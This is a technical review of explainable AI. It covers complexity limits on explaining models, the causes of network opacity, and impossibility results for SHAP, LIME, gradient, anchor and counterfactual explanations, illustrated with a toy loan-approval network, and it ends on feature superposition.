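Random functions are an even harder case. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 1,048,576 possible applications, and if a coin toss decides each one, there is no pattern to find. Rao states that any explanation much shorter than the full table of decisions will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of them. This claim is too strong, because a table of the right answers for 60% of the applications, with "refuse" for the rest, would be wrong on only about 20%. The counting argument in the proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the length of the full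 table, or 189,000 bits, which is still far more than anyone could read. But a model that predicts new cases well can't be random in this way, because the old cases of a random function don't help predict new ones.

### Inputs that never occur

Rao also states the result for average error, which weights each input by how often it occurs, but the result fails in that case. Suppose a network follows the lender's rule on every application people submit, but gives erratic answers on a million impossible ones, such as those with negative incomes. The shortest program for the network might need about a million bits to reproduce those answers. The lender's 60-bit rule is far simpler, and its average error is zero.

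The proof is meant to exclude such cases on the grounds that the network could be described more briefly as a simple function plus corrections for the unused inputs. But the corrections alone might take a million bits, in which case the description is no shorter and there is no contradiction. Rao's further theorem, that a perfect explanation must be as complex as the model, relies on the same step. The theorem holds if the explanation has to match the model on every input, but not if it only has to match on inputs that occur.

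Whether the other inputs should count depends on who wants the explanation. An applicant doesn't need a description of how the network handles negative incomes, but someone testing whether fraudsters could fool it does. Another theorem in Rao's paper supports the distinction. If data with 1,000 dimensions lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the bound on the length of an accurate explanation depends on the 10 dimensions, not the 1,000.

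### One decision at a time

An explanation of one loan refusal doesn't have to reproduce the whole model. Suppose a network refuses everyone with an income below 30,000, but its rule for higher incomes is so complicated that the shortest program for the network has a million bits. "We refuse every application with an income below 30,000" is short, exactly true of this network, and enough to explain why an applicant below that income was refused. It is a sufficient reason, in the sense of the last section. Because it makes no predictions about higher incomes, it isn't an explanation in Rao's sense, and so it doesn't conflict with the complexity gap theorem. Some decisions may have no short sufficient reason, but a high K(f) doesn't show that a particular decision lacks one.

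Rao discusses local explanations, which have to match the model only on inputs close to a given one. Rao correctly argues that, at any given complexity, the best local explanation is at least as accurate in the worst case as the best global one, because a function that is accurate everywhere is also accurate near the given input. Rao then claims that for a score that varies smoothly, the complexity of a local explanation grows only with log(Lr/δ), where L is the maximum rate at which the score can change, r is the radius of the neighbourhood and δ is the error allowed.

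The proof divides the neighbourhood into small regions and assigns one score to each. With d inputs there are roughly (Lr/δ)ᵈ regions, and the proof leaves out the space needed to store their scores. For 20 inputs and Lr/δ = 10, that means about 10²⁰ scores. The claim does hold when the neighbourhood is small enough for a single score to cover it, but then the explanation is just "people very similar to you got about the same score", which doesn't give a reason for the decision.

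*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) contains a newer theorem that does apply to explanations of single outputs, in this case from generative models. If the relation between inputs and outputs is unavoidably complex, keeping the explanations simple means giving up either good performance or complete faithfulness. This constrains a model that writes essays, because a complete explanation would have to account for every word. It hardly constrains explanations of a loan decision, because an approval or refusal is only one bit, however complicated the model is.

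### Rao's claim about regulation

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error at once. In the proof, Rao assumes that the error becomes significant as models grow more complex than people can grasp. But the bound Rao cites doesn't grow with that gap in complexity. For yes-or-no decisions, it guarantees at least one wrong answer, whether the explanation is a thousand bits too short or ten billion. The conclusion therefore follows only if one wrong answer among all possible inputs is more than negligible error.

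Rao also suggests that the EU's AI Act may make contradictory demands of complex models, and that accurate explanations of credit models grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The exponential growth comes from a construction that works for any smooth function, but many smooth functions have much shorter explanations. For example, a scorecard that adds up 50 weighted inputs is smooth, and its 50 weights describe it completely.

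More usefully, the paper suggests that regulators should specify, for each purpose, which inputs matter, how much error is tolerable and what kind of explanation is acceptable. A duty to explain individual refusals would then be much easier to meet than one to explain the entire model. Since nobody can calculate K in general, regulators would usually have to judge the explanations lenders produce, and could seldom prove that a better one was impossible.

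### Where the opacity comes from

If complexity in Rao's sense isn't what makes most networks hard to understand, something else must be. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) considers five properties that might be responsible and distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts can't tell by inspecting it why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. It is training-opaque if they can't tell how its parameters resulted from the training data. Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a model that people already consider transparent, such as a small decision tree, and seeing whether the model becomes opaque.

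Only size causes inference-opacity on this test. Nobody can follow a tree with a million nested conditions, even though each condition is simple. Continuous numbers aren't enough to cause opacity, because people understand a small tree that branches on whether someone is taller than a certain height. Nonlinearity isn't enough either, since people understand the many tax systems that apply a different rate above a threshold. Søgaard also rejects some people's view that the cause is the lack of defined meaning in a network's internal units, because scientists combine variables all the time, as when they use mass as shorthand for volume times density.

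The fifth property, learning from small batches of data in a particular order, causes training-opacity unless the procedure guarantees the same result in any order. Even a network with two parameters has this problem, because thousands of examples may have influenced each parameter. Learning this way doesn't make the finished network harder to follow, since the same parameters could in principle have been set by chance before any training.

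The test relies on intuitions about what people find transparent, and Søgaard admits to having no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity. A single small but inference-opaque model would refute this claim, but Søgaard found none in the literature. The loan network isn't one, because someone who knows the lender's rule can work out what its three activations add up.

Size here means the size of the model as built, not the length of the shortest program. A huge network may be opaque even though it computes a simple function, in which case replacing it with a smaller equivalent would solve the problem. In practice the replacement is usually approximate. Researchers can sometimes remove 19 out of every 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000. Søgaard compares shrinking it further to summarising *The Lord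 of the Rings* on one page and then on half a page, since each cut makes the summary easier to read but loses more of the book. The aim is to minimise a weighted sum of the explanation's size and its disagreement with the network, an objective very close to the two-part code.

### The shortest of the faithful explanations

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, also start from the two-part code, but they don't let brevity make up for errors. Unlike the process behind noisy data, a trained network can be fully inspected, so one can measure how far an explanation departs from the network. They therefore set a limit on unfaithfulness, then look for the most concise explanation within that limit.

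They also require an explanation to describe the network's parts well enough for someone to reconstruct what each one does, and the parts must combine to give the behaviour of the whole. Kolmogorov complexity can't express this, because it depends only on the function the network computes. In the loan example, the written rule always predicts the network's decision, but no one could reconstruct the activations A and C from it. A compositional explanation would state that A adds the answers for income and debt ratio, C adds those for income and missed payments, and approval requires a total of 3. This is longer than "income was below 30,000", but it shows that the missed payment lowered the score.

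A network's layers and units may be a poor way to divide it up, so Gauderis and colleagues propose "compressive refinement", which rewrites the network as simpler parts without changing what it computes. For example, the rewrite could leave out activation B, which plays no role in the decision. Other researchers have similarly used description length to compare sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations in terms of a learned dictionary.

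A shorter description can still be harder to understand. Gauderis and colleagues divide an explanation into a description of the parts and their connections, and a description of how the parts relate to human concepts. A refinement is worthwhile only if it shortens the first description at least as much as it lengthens the second. They prove that compression always helps if the code gives shorter descriptions to parts that people find easier to interpret, but then most of the difficulty is in choosing such a code. They support their choice with a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that performs well.

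The conjecture may be true of many models, but brevity alone doesn't guarantee it. For example, a lender could approve an application if the digit of π at the position given by its file number is odd. The program for this is very short, yet no loan officer could apply it by hand to file number 40,000,000. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, so these measures are a poor model of people. Most research so far has focused on shortening the description of the parts, because its length is easier to measure than how hard people find the parts to interpret.

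## What do feature scores and counterfactuals establish about a trained model?

Most post-hoc explanations used today concern a single decision, not the whole model. Some score each input by how much it contributed to the output. Others give a rule that covers the applicant, or a change that would have reversed the decision. All are short enough for a refusal letter, but applicants will usually read them as information about how the model behaves, such as what would happen if they paid off a debt. Recent theorems show that for complex models, many of these explanations don't support such conclusions.

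### Gradients and LIME

A gradient measures how fast the output would change if each input changed very slightly. It is useless for the lender's written rule, because someone earning slightly more than 28,000 would still be refused, so every entry in the gradient is zero. People therefore take the gradient of the continuous score that a network computes before the lender turns it into a yes or no. SmoothGrad, a variant, averages the gradients at many slightly altered copies of the input. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline b, such as an application with every input at zero, and follows a straight line from there to the real application x. The score for input j is

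$$(x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

which is the average gradient along the line, multiplied by how far the input is from its baseline value.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which runs the model without needing to look inside it. LIME divides the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. It then makes thousands of copies with random parts removed, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies closer to the original. Finally, it fits a linear model to the weighted results using a limited number of the parts, and the coefficients of that linear model are the explanation.

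The user chooses how quickly the weights fall with distance, and this choice can change the explanation. Suppose a simple version of LIME explains the applicant's refusal by switching the three yes-or-no answers about income, debt ratio and missed payments, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. If only the closest copies matter, the low income gets a coefficient of −1 and the other two answers get 0. If all eight combinations count equally, the low income gets −3/4, the low debt ratio +1/4 and the missed payment −1/4. Both fits are correct for their neighbourhoods, but only the narrow one shows that the missed payment made no difference to this applicant.

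### SHAP and the missed payment

SHAP is a scoring method that Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine learning the facts about an applicant one at a time, and noting after each one how much the expected output has changed. A fact's score is its average effect over all the orders in which one could learn them. With d inputs, the score for input j is

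$$\phi_j = \sum_{J \not\ni j} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(J \cup \{j\}) - v(J)\big]$$

where v(J) is the average output when the inputs in J have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among applicants in general.

Suppose applicants meet each of the loan rule's three conditions independently with probability one half. Before anything is known about an applicant, the chance of approval is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The table shows how each fact about the refused applicant changes that chance.

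| Order of the facts | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt ratio, missed payment | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, missed payment, debt ratio | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt ratio, income, missed payment | −1/2 | +1/8 | 0 |
| Debt ratio, missed payment, income | −1/2 | +1/8 | 0 |
| Missed payment, income, debt ratio | −1/4 | 0 | −1/8 |
| Missed payment, debt ratio, income | −1/2 | +1/4 | −1/8 |
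| Average (the SHAP score) | −5/12 | +1/12 | −1/24 |

The scores add up to −3/8, the difference between this applicant's output of 0 and the average of 3/8. The missed payment has a negative score, although removing it would not change the refusal. That score comes entirely from the two orders in which the missed payment comes first, when the debt ratio is still unknown and the missed payment lowers the chance of approval from 3/8 to 1/4. If everyone in the comparison group had a low debt ratio, the missed payment would score zero for the same applicant under the same rule.

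Lundberg and Lee's main argument for these scores is a uniqueness theorem. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the contributions add up to the output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs. These are reasonable rules for dividing up a total, but they don't address what would happen if the applicant changed something.

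The exact calculation needs an average for every subset of the inputs, so software estimates the scores from samples. It usually treats the inputs as independent, so it may combine a student's income with a surgeon's mortgage. The scores then depend partly on the model's output for applicants who could not exist.

### Anchors and counterfactuals

An anchor is a rule that covers the applicant and under which the model nearly always gives the same decision. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes it as a locally "sufficient" condition, so it is a version of the sufficient reason that tolerates exceptions. Its precision is the share of applications under the rule that get the same decision, and its coverage is the share of all applications that fall under the rule. The algorithm estimates the precision of candidate rules by sampling applications. In the *MAnchors* (2025) formalisation,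 it chooses the rule with the largest coverage among those that very probably reach a required precision.

For the refused applicant, the rules "income below 30,000" and "at least one missed payment" each cover half of all applications. The first has a precision of 100% and the second 75%. If the lender required a precision of only 70%, the method could return either rule. Precision also depends on who applies. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) point out that explanations of an animal recogniser could reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

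A counterfactual explanation describes a similar application that would have succeeded. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find one by solving

$$\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the real application x and the altered one x′. The algorithm raises λ step by step until the altered application gets close enough to the desired output, and restarts from several random points in case it gets stuck. For the refused applicant, the answer is an income of 30,000 with everything else unchanged.

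The changes a counterfactual suggests depend heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They then looked for the smallest change to each student's inputs that would give an average prediction. When they measured distance without adjusting for the inputs' different scales, the suggestions included earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. They got sensible answers by dividing each change by the typical spread of that input and adding up the results, which also favours changing few inputs. The suggestions then changed only the exam scores, except that for the two black students they also changed race to white.

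This shows that the network's predictions for those two students depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that doesn't change race does not show that race was irrelevant. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, although they came from the same network. Similarly, the refused applicant would have been approved with an income of 30,000, but some other change might also have worked.

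### Why scores can fail to predict behaviour

People often use SHAP scores to judge how changing an input would affect an outcome. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of clinical trials that took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. They prove that such inferences are unreliable for methods that are both complete and linear, a large family that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

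Two models can give an applicant the same SHAP scores but respond differently to a change in input, even when they use only one input. Suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone, both give 0.4 to an applicant who earns 28,000, and both have an average score of 0.6. Completeness then requires the SHAP score for income to be −0.2 in both cases. But one lender's scores might rise steadily with income, while the other's fall between 26,000 and 30,000 before rising again. A small raise would increase the applicant's score with the first lender and lower it with the second.

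The theorem extends this to any number of inputs. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the applicant, such as "raising this input helps" and "raising it hurts". Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity the chance of correctly rejecting it, each for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

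and a coin toss already achieves 1. The proof gives the model whatever behaviour one likes near the applicant, then adjusts it far away until the scores come out as required. This works for any class of models that can represent simple piecewise linear functions, which includes neural networks of moderate size. For a small enough change, the plain gradient does answer the question, because it ignores what happens far away.

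A worst-case theorem leaves open whether trained networks behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether feature scores could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. They found the true answers by running each network on altered inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular datasets, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but on the image datasets every method was close to guessing.

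Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. Many questions need fewer runs. To find out whether the missed payment made a difference to the refusal, the lender only has to delete it and run the network once.

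### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* whether an explanation of one decision allows any conclusion about the model's other decisions. They first posted the paper in 2025 and gave it a new main definition in a November 2026 revision.

If the applicant knows only that the decision depends on the three yes-or-no answers, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, because there are eight combinations of answers and two possible decisions for each. The refusal eliminates half of them and leaves 128. Of these, 64 fit the counterfactual that a sufficient income would have led to approval, 16 fit the anchor that everyone with a low income gets refused, and only one fits the SHAP scores. So an applicant who also knew that people meet each condition half the time could work out the lender's whole rule from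 −5/12, +1/12 and −1/24, including the fact that the missed payment made no difference. Hardly anyone would do this, and a quick reading of the scores suggests that the missed payment did make a difference.

In general, let F be the set of functions that the model might be, given what the recipient already knows. Let f be the actual model, x₀ the applicant, and E(f, x₀) the explanation. Günther and colleagues define

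$$F_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in F : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$F_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in F_{\text{predict}} : E(g,x_0) = E(f,x_0)\}$$

The first set contains the functions that fit the decision, and the second those that also fit the explanation. (For methods with several valid answers, such as anchors, the given explanation only has to be valid for g.) An explanation is non-trivial if it eliminates at least one function. This is a low bar, since the eliminated functions might differ from the rest only at a single point. For an explanation to be informative, it must also limit the model's possible decisions on other people. Draw a random sample S of n applicants, and write F|_S for all the patterns of output that functions in F can produce on S. The explanation is informative for that n if

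$$\Pr\big(F_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq F_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

For an explanation to be informative, there must be some chance of drawing a sample on which it rules out a pattern of decisions that was possible before. "We refused you because our model's decision was to refuse" fails this test, although it is perfectly faithful. SHAP explanations can also be faithful without being informative. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent, meaning that inputs with the same explanation always get the same output. But this only guarantees that the applicant can use the scores to work out a decision they already know.

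The main results, for inputs that vary continuously, depend on how complicated the model might be.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on the gradient's size | Functions whose gradient is limited in size and in how fast it changes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
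| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Trees of any depth, continuous and differentiable functions | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Closest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth, continuous and differentiable functions |

The proofs of the negative results all use the same trick. They start with any function that fits the decision and any finite sample of other applicants. For gradients, the proof changes the function only inside a ball around x₀ that is too small to contain anyone in the sample, so that the gradient at x₀ is the reported one. The function now fits the explanation and its outputs on the sample haven't changed, so the gradient rules out no pattern of decisions on that sample. The trick fails if the gradient can't change quickly, because then a gradient at one point limits the function for some distance around it.

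A counterfactual that may not be the closest one shows the model's decision at only one point besides the applicant's own. If the model could be any function, approval at an income of 30,000 implies nothing about the decision at 30,001. If the lender can guarantee that the counterfactual is the closest one, every application nearer to the applicant's must get the same decision the applicant got, so the explanation covers a whole region. A limit on how fast the model's score can change also helps, provided that the lender reports the score at the counterfactual.

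SHAP is a more surprising case because it uses the model's outputs far from the applicant. But its scores depend only on the overall average output and on the outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. If incomes and debt ratios vary continuously, a random sample will almost surely contain no such people. A deep enough tree can therefore produce any outputs for the sample and still match the applicant's SHAP scores, because its outputs elsewhere can be adjusted to keep the overall average the same. SHAP is uninformative even for sums of one-input trees of unlimited depth, although it recovers each input's contribution to such a model exactly.

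Anchors can fail to settle a decision because they allow exceptions. If a rule is 95% precise, a deep tree can place the other 5% of cases anywhere, including around every person in the sample. An anchor without exceptions, such as "income below 30,000" in the loan example, determines the decision for everyone it covers.

Collecting more explanations doesn't help if there are finitely many and any anchors among them don't overlap, because each explanation constrains the function only in places that can be left out of the sample.

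### How much the theorems rule out

The two kinds of explanation that remain informative for complicated models, closest counterfactuals and anchors without exceptions, are hard to obtain for networks. Counterfactual software generally searches for a nearby point without proving that it is the closest, and sampling can't prove that an anchor has no exceptions. The complexity results of Barceló and colleagues help explain why. Even for networks with yes-or-no inputs, no known fast method always settles either question.

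The negative results are limited in scope. They call an explanation "uninformative" if the recipient can't rule anything out with certainty, not even bizarre functions. A trained credit model is unlikely to contain a hidden exception around each member of a random sample. Günther and colleagues leave merely probable conclusions for later work. Their theorems cover only tabular data, and the negative ones rely on continuous inputs, so those don't apply to the 256 rules counted above. But experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that SHAP's weakness isn't confined to bizarre functions.

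The positive results are also limited because an explanation counts as informative if it excludes anything at all. The proof for trees of depth K requires a sample large enough for a tree to use up all 2ᴷ of its leaves, which means over a billion people for a depth of 30. Günther and colleagues say that informativeness is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and that the natural next step is to measure the amount of information.

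They propose adding facts about the model to the explanation. For gradients, the lender would also report a radius r and a number δ, and guarantee that the gradients at any two points within distance r of the applicant differ by at most δ times the distance between those points. Gradients then become informative for all functions with continuous, bounded gradients. An applicant could learn that each extra 1,000 of income raises the score by about 0.02, and that this holds for every application within a stated distance. The applicant needs to know only how much the gradient can vary nearby, not that the whole model is simple. But the lender has to establish the guarantee for its network, and testing a finite number of points isn't enough without a known limit on how much the gradient can change between them.

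### Disagreement and manipulation

In practice, people tend to compute several explanations and compare them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

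Krishna and colleagues compared six methods for scoring features, including LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients. On a neural network trained with data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On a news classifier, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. LIME and SHAP agreed much more on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored patches instead of single pixels. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses indicated that they either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

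The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the loan example, the missed payment gets −1/24 from SHAP, 0 from a narrow LIME and −1/4 from a wide one. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Something similar probably explains a pattern in Krishna and colleagues' tabular results, where gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures only how steep the function is near the applicant, while the second also depends on how large the input is or how far it is from a baseline. A refusal letter that lists scores rarely states what they measure.

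This also lets a dishonest lender try several methods and settings and send whichever explanation looks most harmless, without falsifying anything. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that model owners can also manipulate the explanations themselves, and that outsiders have difficulty detecting this by auditing explanations afterwards. LIME and SHAP, for example, are vulnerable because they test the model on artificial inputs, which a model can treat differently from real ones. Even an honest lender could have chosen another model that fits the data equally well and produces different explanations.

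*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training. This might produce simpler models, on which the methods' results differ less. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, so agreement alone is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

### Debugging and exploration

Defenders of these methods reply that the methods helped find faults in models long before anyone proved theorems about them. In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier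 would have failed on messages from other sources, but its accuracy gave no reason to suspect this. In other experiments, non-experts used LIME to pick the better of two classifiers and to improve a bad one by removing misleading words.

This success is compatible with the impossibility results, because the developers could check the explanation rather than trust it. They could count how often "Posting" appeared in each group, delete it and test the classifier again. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are a useful heuristic for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional false lead does little harm. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* likewise treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks.

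Some evidence also suggests that explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. In the user study in *Anchors*, people who saw anchors predicted a model's outputs on new cases more precisely, and with less effort, than people who saw linear explanations or none. This may be because anchors specify which cases they cover, while readers have to guess how far a list of scores applies.

Unlike a developer, an applicant who is told that the missed payment counted against them can't test this by rerunning the network without it. They may spend months repairing their credit record when only a higher income would have helped. The lender can run that test in a fraction of a second, so it should do so before citing the missed payment as a reason.

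## How does a network store more features than it has dimensions?

Rerunning a network on altered applications shows which inputs affected a decision, but not what the network did with them. Finding that out requires looking at the activations, which a network computes in groups called layers. A layer has as many dimensions as it has activations, but it can represent far more features than it has dimensions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, a language model that scores more than 128,000 possible next words and word fragments from a layer of 4,096 activations.

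### Directions and interference

On the usual account, each feature has a direction, which is a list of how much the feature adds to each activation. If f is a feature's value and w its direction, the layer's activations h are the sum

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n$$

The loan network fits this account exactly. A sufficient income adds 1 to A and 1 to C, so its direction in (A, B, C) is (1, 0, 1). A low debt ratio has the direction (1, 1, 0), and a record free of missed payments has (0, 1, 1). These directions aren't perpendicular, so reading along one also picks up the others. Reading along the income direction means adding A and C. Half of that sum is the income answer plus interference, which is half of each of the other two answers.

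The interference is useful in this network. The decision depends on A + C, so the debt ratio and the missed payments affect it only by interfering with income. The earlier readout of income, half of A + C − B, cancels out their effects. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the direction in which a layer stores a feature from the direction used to read it. Storage directions can overlap without interference if each feature's reading direction is perpendicular to the storage directions of all the other features. With three activations, this is possible for at most three independent features. With four or more, some interference remains whichever reading directions are used, and the layer is in superposition.

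Overlap also helps explain why a single activation, or neuron, is often polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that its layer is in superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other. Random starting parameters can also put two features on one neuron even when the layer has more than enough room for both. And people may see patterns that mean little. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the inputs that produced the highest readings along random directions, and found coherent themes about as often as they did for trained neurons.

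### The toy models of 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to use superposition without anyone designing them to. They invented the features, so they knew exactly what each network had to store. Each feature was absent with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. In one experiment the network had to squeeze 20 features into 5 activations and then reconstruct them as

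$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

where x lists the feature values, the columns of W are the feature directions, b is an adjustable offset for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Errors on the first feature cost the most, and each later feature mattered 0.7 times as much as the one before.

Without the ReLU, the network stored the five most important features and dropped the rest, however rare the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were common, but as they became rarer, it began to store less important features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and eventually all the features overlapped. The ReLU makes this worthwhile because it removes negative interference. When only one feature of an opposite pair is present, the ReLU changes the other's negative reading to zero, which is correct. A negative offset can also remove small positive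 interference, although it weakens the true readings.

The arrangements were surprisingly regular. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions, it kept only two if features were always present. It kept four, in two opposite pairs, if each was absent 80% of the time, and all five, in a pentagon, at 90%. Larger networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions combined many small shapes of this kind. One can work out what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

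$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1. The fraction is 1 for a feature that overlaps with no other, 3/4 in a tetrahedron, 2/3 in a triangle, 1/2 in an opposite pair and 2/5 in a pentagon. Small changes in the data could also cause sudden jumps. If one of the five features in a pentagon became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and rearranged the other four as two pairs.

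Features that occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, while those that never did tended to get opposite ones. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly due to their setup, and Shi and colleagues report that other training objectives and correlated data produce different shapes. The more lasting result is that superposition is useful when features are rare and the readout is nonlinear.

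### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which needs only one activation. Suppose the lender's network has to keep track of two warning flags, a recent bankruptcy (f₁) and a fraud alert (f₂). Each is present on 5% of applications, independently of the other. The network stores them in opposite directions as

$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

and reads the bankruptcy as ReLU(h) and the fraud alert as ReLU(−h). The table compares this with the best linear readout of the bankruptcy, which is 0.05 + h/2.

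| Flags present | Share of applications | h | ReLU readout of bankruptcy | Linear readout of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Bankruptcy only | 4.75% | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Fraud alert only | 4.75% | −1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 0.05 |

The ReLU readout fails only when both flags are present, so its mean squared error is 0.0025. The variance of the flag, which is the error from always guessing the average, is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The readout therefore leaves about 5% of the variance unexplained. If p is the probability of each flag, the explained share is

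$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

which approaches 1 as the flags become rarer. The linear readout has an error of 0.02375, exactly half the variance, and no linear readout can do better at any p. The two flags contribute equally to the variation in h, and a linear readout that goes up for a bankruptcy has to go down by the same amount for a fraud alert. Rounding its results to 0 or 1 would solve the problem, but rounding is itself a nonlinear step.

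The network could instead have used its one activation for the bankruptcy flag and ignored the fraud alert flag. Its total error would have been 0.05, ten times the 0.005 it gets by storing both. Storing both stops being better when each flag is present at least half the time.

Researchers often test whether a network represents something by fitting a linear readout, called a probe, to its activations. A mediocre result like the one here doesn't show that the information is missing. The average error also doesn't show which applicants are affected. An applicant with both flags has the same activation as one with neither, so no readout can tell them apart. If the flags are independent, 25 applicants in 10,000 have both. If two-fifths of the people with one flag also had the other, 200 would have both, and the ReLU readout would leave 42% of the variance unexplained instead of 5%.

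### How wide a layer has to be

In a large network, many features are present at once. Suppose a layer with m activations stores n features, at most k of which are present at a time. How large m must be depends on how the features are read out and on what the readout must guarantee.

| Readout | Width | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | k² log n is enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary | Small error on every combination of k features |
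| One linear map | k log n is enough | Small error with high probability on a given combination, if the directions are random |
| Sparse optimisation | k log(n/k) is enough | Exact recovery of every combination, if the directions are suitable |

The widths leave out constant factors, some of which depend on the permitted error. Garg and colleagues proved the bounds in the first row. Sparse optimisation, a much older method, searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activations, rather than using a fixed formula for each feature. Doubling k roughly doubles the width this method needs, but roughly quadruples the width needed by a linear map that has to work on every combination.

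The square comes from the worst case. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, some positively and some negatively. If the interference from all k features has the same sign, it adds up to about k/√m, so m has to grow with k² to keep it small. In most combinations the interference partly cancels, and the total is closer to √k/√m, so m only has to grow with k. The second row comes from *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026), which proves this for random directions.

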